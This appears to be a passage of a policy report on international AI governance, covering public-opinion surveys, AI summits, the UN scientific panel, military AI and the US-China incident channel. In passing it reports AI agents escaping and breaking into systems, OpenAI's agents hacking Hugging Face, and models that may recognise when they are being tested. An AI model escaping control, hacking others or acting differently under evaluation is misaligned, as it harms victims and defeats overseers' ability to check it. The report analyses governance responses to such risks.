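Neither result shows what Americans think of an agreement with China. Someone who wants both safety and a lead might welcome a pact that slows both countries, or might reject it because it would let China catch up. A pollster would have to describe the pact to respondents, varying whether China joins and whether inspectors can check China's compliance. Both polls also predate the escapes and break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

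In an experiment on climate agreements, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany pairs of possible agreements with randomly chosen features. Support was higher when more countries took part, when costs were lower, and when a country that missed its target faced a small penalty. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting emissions only if others did the same. People preferred that their own country keep cutting emissions and punish countries that did not by other means, such as trade sanctions, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

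So people like wide participation, but their support for their own country's restraint does not necessarily depend on it. AI could well be different, because a country that slows its AI alone may fear for its security, while one that cuts emissions alone pays more for energy. Support for restraint would then depend much more on whether the rival also holds back, and on proof that it is doing so.

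Evidence from China is more limited. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to contradict their government's enthusiasm for the technology. The question was also not about treaties, and a person who thinks AI is useful can still want a rule against letting it launch missiles.

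People in third countries don't have much confidence in either rival to regulate AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. A deal made by the United States and China alone would start with low public trust in the countries they might want to follow it.

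Opinion surveys can show whether voters would punish a leader for joining a framework, but not whether the framework works. Voters' reactions matter in the United States, where a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They matter less for the informal understandings that the Trump administration prefers, and even less in China.

### Where the evidence conflicts

The statistical studies suggest that treaties from smaller forums work better, while the surveys find that the public prefers agreements with more countries. Both findings could be right, since the terms that attract the most signatories may be too weak to change much. For AI, a small group that excludes China can have strict rules but does not bind the main rival, while a large group that includes China may have to drop the most important rules.

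The findings about information conflict less than they seem to. Poirier and Hoffman found no benefit from oversight and transparency provisions, yet the RAND players wanted information more than almost anything else. Such provisions usually reveal whether a government is keeping a long-term promise, whereas the players wanted to know who had attacked them so that they would not strike the wrong country. No study in the synthesis tested whether agreements help with identifying an attacker, because the synthesis pooled general treaties and not emergency channels.

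Crisis games also make cooperation look more likely than the statistical studies do. Players say what they want on the day of the disaster, before anyone has negotiated terms or had a chance to cheat, while the statistical studies cover what governments did over many years. Real behaviour should carry more weight in judging whether a lasting limit on AI would hold. It is less useful for predicting the first week of an emergency, when two governments might need to exchange a few facts quickly and would not have time to negotiate a treaty.

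## The record of multilateral AI governance since 2023

Governments have endorsed many texts about AI since 2023, but almost none are binding. The United States and China have both accepted several of the vaguest texts, but at least one of them has usually stayed out of those with more specific commitments.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They promised to study the risks together, to develop policies at home and to meet again.

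On the second day, a smaller group met leading AI companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, including the United States but not China. Practical work on testing therefore began without China.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 went furthest on safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds beyond which a model would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were a model that helps terrorists or other private groups get chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight. Both dangers threaten Washington and Beijing. China took part in the discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised to publish safety frameworks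 explaining how they would measure the risks of their models.

The ministers wanted proposals for these thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but France focused that summit on investment and the spread of AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a short declaration on access, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain thought the text did not sufficiently address global governance and national security, while the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. Many of the companies had kept their promise to publish safety frameworks, but none presented one at the summit.

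The Delhi summit in February 2026 brought both rivals back. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements when the text appeared. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92: ninety countries, including Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration mostly "takes note" of voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools, training workers and saving energy. Its section on secure and trusted AI favours "industry-led voluntary measures", but the word "safety" does not appear anywhere in the declaration.

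| Summit | Who signed | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Risks of the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | Refused | Signed | Access, jobs, environment |
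| Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | Access and growth |

None of the four texts is binding. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi while the promises on safety became weaker, which fits Poirier and Hoffman's finding that treaties have smaller effects when more countries negotiate them. But a new American administration also took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and most of the countries that joined later have no company that builds leading models. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the new agenda to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of being left out.

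Brookings also suggests that the United States showed some openness to voluntary cooperation by signing the declaration in Delhi. That seems right, although the declaration was easy for the Americans to sign. Their delegation had come to promote exports of American AI, and the text supported spreading the technology without restricting anyone who sells it.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

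### Company reports and a binding treaty

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since the Paris summit, companies have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they find and manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare developers' accounts of their testing. Companies can decline to take part, and nobody checks whether the accounts are true.

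G7 ministers updated the questions in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe efforts to draw on more sources of data and to encourage use of the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, France, that June, but their texts did not mention the process. Their firmest AI commitments concerned children, for example through chatbots that adapt their language to a user's age. France also brought executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders.

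China is not a member of the G7, so this reporting covers only one side of the rivalry. It could still be useful to Beijing, since the answers are public.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, produced the period's only AI treaty meant to be legally binding. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, so it leaves out much of what rival powers fear from each other. China took no part in the negotiations, and the United States will not be bound unless it ratifies the treaty.

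### How the UN panel came about

In 2024 the United States and China each introduced a nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, computers and data they need to use and govern AI. That September, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a regular dialogue among governments.

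The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States let the resolution pass, although the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the American delegate demanded a vote on a different resolution at the same meeting and was alone in opposing it.

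The panel's main task is to produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy. The panel synthesises existing research but does not inspect companies or test their models, and its remit excludes military AI.

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel's 40 seats. After an independent review, Guterres proposed a list of members, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States asked for the vote, and only it and Paraguay opposed the list. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel has two members from the United States and two from China. All four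 serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports. She told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so this is a weak argument against it. The objection makes more sense as a worry about later regulation, because governments that want rules could cite the panel's findings.

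### What the panel found

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central point is that governments that wait for firm evidence before regulating AI may act too late. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said that scientists cannot currently rule out a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether caused by malicious people or by the systems themselves (United Nations, 2026).

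According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the panel found that AI is improving faster than people can measure it. Models may have memorised public test questions, and some may recognise when they are being tested. The panel treats AI agents as a turning point for governance, because rules written for chatbots do not fit systems that browse the web, run code and work with other agents. It also found that a few companies and countries control the development of leading models. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, more than half the world's total.

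The panel had only a few months to work, and it listed the risk of chemical and biological misuse and the practical effect of governance tools among the gaps in its knowledge. Both are among the things a government would most want to know about when deciding whether to join an agreement. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

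Participants in a July 2026 forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the main international bodies were converging on the same list of risks, partly because the UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* agree. That agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. It is more valuable that scientists from the United States, China and Russia signed the same account. But they do not speak for their governments, and neither the American nor the Chinese government funds the panel, whose donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and an American foundation.

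### The first Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the panel's report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The United States had voted against the panel five months earlier, but it still attended, at working level, when the panel presented its findings. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

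The meeting's main product was a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, for the protection of children and human rights, and for more cooperation, but it sets no rules. Some participants in the July forum welcomed the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

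During the preparations, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months and compared the priorities of different groups. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies. Anyone could write in, so the submissions are not a representative sample of world opinion. The difference still makes sense, because most governments have no leading AI developer to restrain, and many worry more that their citizens will lack access to the technology than that a foreign laboratory will lose control of it.

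The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. A rule requiring AI models to be tested is of little use to a health ministry that cannot test them. Training people to evaluate AI would serve both priorities, while subsidised access to a model that nobody in the country can check would serve only one.

The Dialogue's future is uncertain. Under Resolution 79/325, it should meet every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, but participants in the July forum pointed out that it has a mandate for only one more session. That session will be in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. More than 500 of the written submissions contained requests for the process to continue. The panel's mandate runs until 2029, so the panel could outlast the Dialogue, which was set up to hear its reports.

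### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports the UN process and is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to help countries cooperate on innovation and build up their own AI, to narrow what Chinese officials call the "intelligence gap".

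No Western country signed, and few African ones did. The small number of African signatories is more surprising, because the organisation says it wants to help countries with little computing power. Participants in the July forum noted that few high-level figures signed and that large emerging economies predominated. They saw the launch as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

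People disagree about whether this is cooperation or a bid for influence, and it could well be both. The Soviet Union, for example, gave smallpox vaccine to friendly governments and also helped to end the disease. China's most useful contribution to other countries' AI so far has been open-weight models, which anyone can download without joining an organisation. An organisation would have to offer something more, such as training, shared computing power or common standards. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in his address to the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. Common standards can make AI safer and easier to use across borders, but if Chinese engineers write most of them, Chinese suppliers will also find it easier to sell their products.

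The United States competes for the same countries. In Delhi it offered loans, volunteers and a scheme to include local companies in American technology exports. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) called the United States "the only AI superpower willing and able to truly empower partner nations". Buyers have some reason to doubt this. After Washington delayed the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, many members of its supply-chain group, Pax Silica, wanted assurance that they would keep access to American models. Some companies have turned to Chinese models because American ones are less accessible or cost more.

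So the two rivals compete over the job that most governments rank first. Poorer countries may gain, since each side has to make a better offer than the other. They also risk splitting into two camps with different standards and separate channels for reporting incidents. Several participants in the July forum feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would together push the discussion towards such a split.

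One way to judge the new organisation will be by whether it ever asks anything of Chinese developers, such as promptly notifying other members when an AI agent escapes. The material made public at the July launch contained no such requests.

### Military AI

The UN panel and the Dialogue leave out military AI, so governments discuss it elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to use military AI responsibly. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more substantive "blueprint for action" that included a passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

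At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, since no government wants to hold back while its adversaries go ahead. None of the three summit texts is binding, so a country could have signed in A Coruña without giving up any weapons. Countries that still refuse to sign may fear that voluntary principles will later become binding, or may see no benefit in signing if their rival does not.

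Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Countries began discussing them in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The United States, China and Russia are members. The leading proposal would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with the laws of war and regulate the rest. A group of experts has drafted possible elements of an agreement, and in September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to begin negotiating a treaty. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block negotiations.

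Countries that want a treaty have therefore also gone to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In November 2025, one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years. A large majority can pressure the countries that develop these weapons but cannot bind them.

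In 2023, Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the experts' mandate required them to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. That July, Guterres was still appealing for controls when he opened the Global Dialogue. A month earlier, Trump had ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. He had also told the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products.

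The agreement between Trump and Xi in November to keep humans involved in military decisions partly overlaps with the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse. China may have preferred to deal directly with its main rival, or it may have changed its mind in the two years between. In either case, the summits had put the idea into diplomatic language that about 60 countries already accepted, which may have made it easier for the two leaders to adopt.

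### The American objection and a modest role for the UN

Trump restated his position at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "robust regulation" instead. The difference matters because someone who rejects globalist regulation could still accept strict national rules. Trump's earlier attack on a "globalist scheme" at the UN makes the first version plausible, but in both versions he also rejects "anything" that would stifle the technology.

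APEC leaders adopted a statement on digital technologies the same day, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). APEC decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the statement. As in Delhi, it accepted a multilateral text about jobs and growth.

Kratsios had made a fuller case in Delhi, where he argued that governance must be local because countries have different needs, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He dismissed many international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" and complained that the Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

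The record supports part of this criticism, since most of the texts since 2023 have been close to symbolic. But the complaint about fear does not describe the governments in the Dialogue, which ranked capacity-building above safety, much as Kratsios would. An international body can also act without taking away a country's freedom to decide. The scientific panel tells governments what researchers know and leaves the decisions to them.

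One speaker at the July forum supported a modest role for the UN, comparing it to an orchestra conductor who coordinates existing institutions and does not create new frameworks. The UN could, for example, help the G7, the Shanghai organisation and national safety institutes describe incidents in the same terms, so that each could understand the others' reports. No government would have to accept a limit on its AI. The panel can also continue without American approval, because its members are already in office and other countries pay for it.

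American cooperation would still make a difference. The panel depends on existing research, and most of the information about the leading models belongs to American companies, which have no duty to share it with the UN. Participants in the July forum agreed that American involvement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to an incident with an open-weight model. The two governments agreed to bilateral talks that September.

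### Rules, evidence, checks and membership

The forums have done poorly at making rules, and none has produced a binding limit on AI that covers both rivals. China never signed the most specific safety promise, the shared thresholds agreed in Seoul, and the thresholds were off the agenda by the next summit. The promises companies made in Seoul lasted better, perhaps because each company could keep its own without waiting for the others.

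International verification has not begun. Governments examine some models, but only domestically and with the developer's agreement. In the United States, a June 2026 order lets companies give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, but participation is expressly voluntary. No foreign official has a right to see the results. Even participants in the July forum, most of whom follow these matters closely, complained that they could see little of how the leading laboratories manage risks internally.

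The forums have been more successful at bringing in third countries, which a deal between Washington and Beijing could not have done. Ninety countries endorsed the Delhi text and 163 came to Geneva, compared with about 30 at Bletchley. So far, though, these countries have gained only a chance to be heard and a number of voluntary schemes. Their votes have not changed either rival's position on autonomous weapons, and the offers of money and computing power come mainly from governments with technology to sell.

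International frameworks have added most by helping governments share information, although governments share published science and not reports of near misses. Some American states are ahead of the international bodies on incident reporting. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident so that a company reports the same event in the same way to both.

In one case, shared evidence also appears to have influenced a rival's policy. Participants in the July forum said that Chinese AI law now includes the international safety reports' categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks). Chinese officials reportedly use these categories to track problems, but adopting them does not in itself restrain companies. The participants disagreed about whether Beijing will need to see evidence of AGI before it takes catastrophic risks seriously, or whether the newest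 American models have already begun to change its mind.

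## Direct dealings between the United States and China on AI

While the multilateral forums were producing non-binding texts, the United States and China also held direct talks. The closest precedent for these talks is the two countries' 2015 agreement on hacking, which seemed to work for about two years.

### The cyber theft agreement of 2015

At a summit in Washington in September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies compete. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Hackers had recently stolen the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, and American officials suspected China. The promise would not have covered that theft, which served intelligence agencies rather than companies.

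The Obama administration had applied pressure first. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into companies. Shortly before Xi's visit, officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate, and the administration did not impose the sanctions.

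The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to hold ministerial meetings twice a year, and to set up a hotline for resolving problems with those requests. Ministers first met on 1 December 2015, less than ten weeks after the summit. They agreed on guidelines for making requests and planned a joint exercise for the following spring.

Chinese intrusions did fall. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it reported that their successful break-ins had dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

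The agreement may not have caused the drop, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American threats had all contributed. Hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would explain some of the drop. If Xi had already decided to restrain his hackers, he gave up little by signing. Studies of treaties face the same selection problem, since states may sign agreements they would have followed anyway. But American pressure also began before the summit, so the early drop does not show that diplomacy had no effect.

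The improvement faded. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war and the regular ministerial meetings had lapsed, so China had less to lose by breaking its promise.

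Britain obtained a similar promise from Xi in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted nearly the same one in November. In December 2018 Britain publicly accused China of breaking both. Extending the promise to more countries gave other victims grounds to complain, but their complaints did not stop the hacking.

The 2015 agreement was easier to check than most promises about AI would be, because victims and security companies could find intruders on their own networks without anyone inspecting offices in China. The danger it addressed also came mainly from one of the two governments. Its lesser-known provision, in which the two governments agreed to help each other against criminals, is the part closest to today's AI talks.

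### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

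Biden and Xi made more progress on one narrow point. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a similar passage.

The Lima statement required little of either side. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance. The statement did show that the two governments could agree on wording about AI and both publish it.

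### The Beijing summit and its aftermath

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue. Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, the month before. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that the release raised concern in both capitals.

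For months, little seemed to come of it. Chow noted in July that the governments had announced few details. Just before the September summit, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already said that the promise of the new channels was uncertain.

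The first session took place in September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held it during the eighth round of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

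Trump publicly opposed new limits on AI. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took the contrast as a sign that the administration's private diplomacy went further than its public position. That seems right, though a system for sending warnings does not limit what either side builds, so Trump could want one and still oppose guardrails.

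### Two texts from one summit

Each government published its own list of results after the summit. The White House wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
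| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

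The two versions match closely enough to show that negotiators had agreed on most of the wording. The clear difference is the name for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake", and the White House announced that both leaders would use his term, "super intelligence". Beijing does not appear to have adopted it. In the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, in November, Xi still talks about artificial intelligence, while Trump talks about super intelligence.

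The difference in names is probably harmless while both sides mean AI in general, but it could cause trouble if one of them wanted to avoid sending a warning. An American official could argue that an ordinary coding agent that broke into a Chinese network was not "super intelligence" in the usual sense, although the Chinese text rules out that argument.

According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This is separate from the AI channel, so officials would need to know which line to use if an AI system caused a dangerous encounter between two warships.

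### What nobody has defined

The most basic gap is that the White House did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what kinds of notification the two sides would give each other.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. China had not listed testing or human judgement as subjects for the dialogue, so those two topics may have been American hopes.

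A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

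These gaps affect one another. If the threshold is too low, Chinese and American companies will produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them. If it is too high, an official may spend the crucial first day deciding whether an event qualifies. The person on duty must also be able to judge what has happened. A diplomat can pass on a message within minutes but may not be able to say whether an escaped agent can copy itself.

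The governments may have settled some of this in private. It is also still early, since the ministers in 2015 took almost ten weeks to agree on their guidelines. But both governments had promised another exchange for November 2026. The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month does not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither does AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards.

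The choice of negotiators could matter as much as the definitions. China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of the trade consultations and promised to follow up through them. Bessent and He meet often and have their leaders' attention, which the officials in Geneva may have lacked. But neither man runs his country's cyber defences, and the trade relationship is fragile. At the September summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If the tariffs return, one side might stop answering AI alerts to put pressure on the other, much as Russia withheld nuclear data during the war in Ukraine.

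### Bessent's account of the military understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

Of those two phrases, the first covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, while the second covers only major actions and would leave smaller ones to the machine. Later in the interview Bessent used the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but he did not say what counts as major.

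"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word both governments used in Lima. An officer given ten seconds to approve a software-generated list of targets is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. The new understanding therefore covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but may require less human control in each.

The official Chinese account, in Xiong's (2026) *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is more general. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account mentions neither military decisions nor a mechanism. Trump's only reference to AI in it is a call for more cooperation in areas such as "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

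Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described and thought the general phrase covered it. Or he may have only repeated a line he had used in Washington, which Bessent then presented as a specific military commitment. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because Beijing published the commitment itself after the Lima meeting in 2024. Until it does so again, the understanding rests on the word of one American minister, who had just called it a major achievement of the trip.

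### How far the threat is shared

The first year of these talks offers a test of the idea that a common danger brings rivals together. The results are mixed.

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no conflict, saying that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military decisions. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Although criminals who attack both countries are a shared threat, Bessent treated the models they use as a Chinese threat to be met with American superiority.

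Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had described the opposite experience to the UN Security Council in September. When OpenAI's agents hacked his company, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China instead. Roytburg reports this as support for Xi's view that open models make companies safer. One case cannot establish that, and Delangue's business depends on open models. The case does show that the same kind of Chinese model can help both an attacker and a victim, so a government that simply tried to keep such models out would also lose their use in defense.

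Each side has also suspected that warnings about AI serve the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both sides softened their tone before the summit. But if an American laboratory discovered a dangerous behaviour in its model and asked both countries to pause, officials in either capital might again look for a hidden motive before considering the evidence.

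The governments seem to agree on misuse. Xi proposed in Washington that they "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and the American proposal for alerts concerned threats to national security, which would include serious attacks by criminals or terrorists. The two governments have also recently fought crime together. According to Xinhua's September list, joint drug investigations led to dozens of arrests in the two countries. The suspects in those cases were within reach of one government or the other.

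### An incident in a third country

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model. A gang in Thailand downloads it, removes its safeguards and runs it on rented servers in Brazil. Over one weekend, the gang's AI agents lock the computers of hospitals in Ohio, Guangdong and Kenya and demand payment.

American investigators soon find that the attackers are using a Chinese model. This is weak evidence of who is behind the attack, because anyone can download the model, but some officials will suspect Beijing. The incident channel would be most useful at this point. The Americans ask whether China knows anything, and Chinese officials reply that hospitals in Guangdong have the same problem. Samples of the software from Guangdong would be stronger evidence than a denial, which Beijing would also issue if it were responsible, because the Americans could compare them with what they found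 in Ohio. The two governments could do this within hours, without involving anyone else, and it might prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

It is unclear whether either side would have to use the channel. Bessent described it as a way for a government to give notice of a serious incident involving "its" models. The model here is Chinese, but neither Beijing nor the company is running it, and the Americans may learn of the attack first. Officials in each capital could reasonably think the other should send the alert. If only threats to national security qualify, they could also disagree about whether an attack that locks a few hospitals' systems is serious enough.

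After the first day, much of the work lies outside the two countries.

| Task | What the two governments could do alone | Whom else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the attackers | Compare software samples from Ohio and Guangdong | Brazil, for the servers' records |
| Limit the model's spread | Ask the Chinese developer and American websites to remove it | Websites elsewhere, though nobody can recall existing copies |
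| Protect other targets | Tell their own hospitals which weakness to repair | Kenya and every other country that uses the same software |
| Shut down the servers | Press the cloud company, if it is American or Chinese | Brazilian police and courts |
| Arrest the gang | Share evidence | Thai police |

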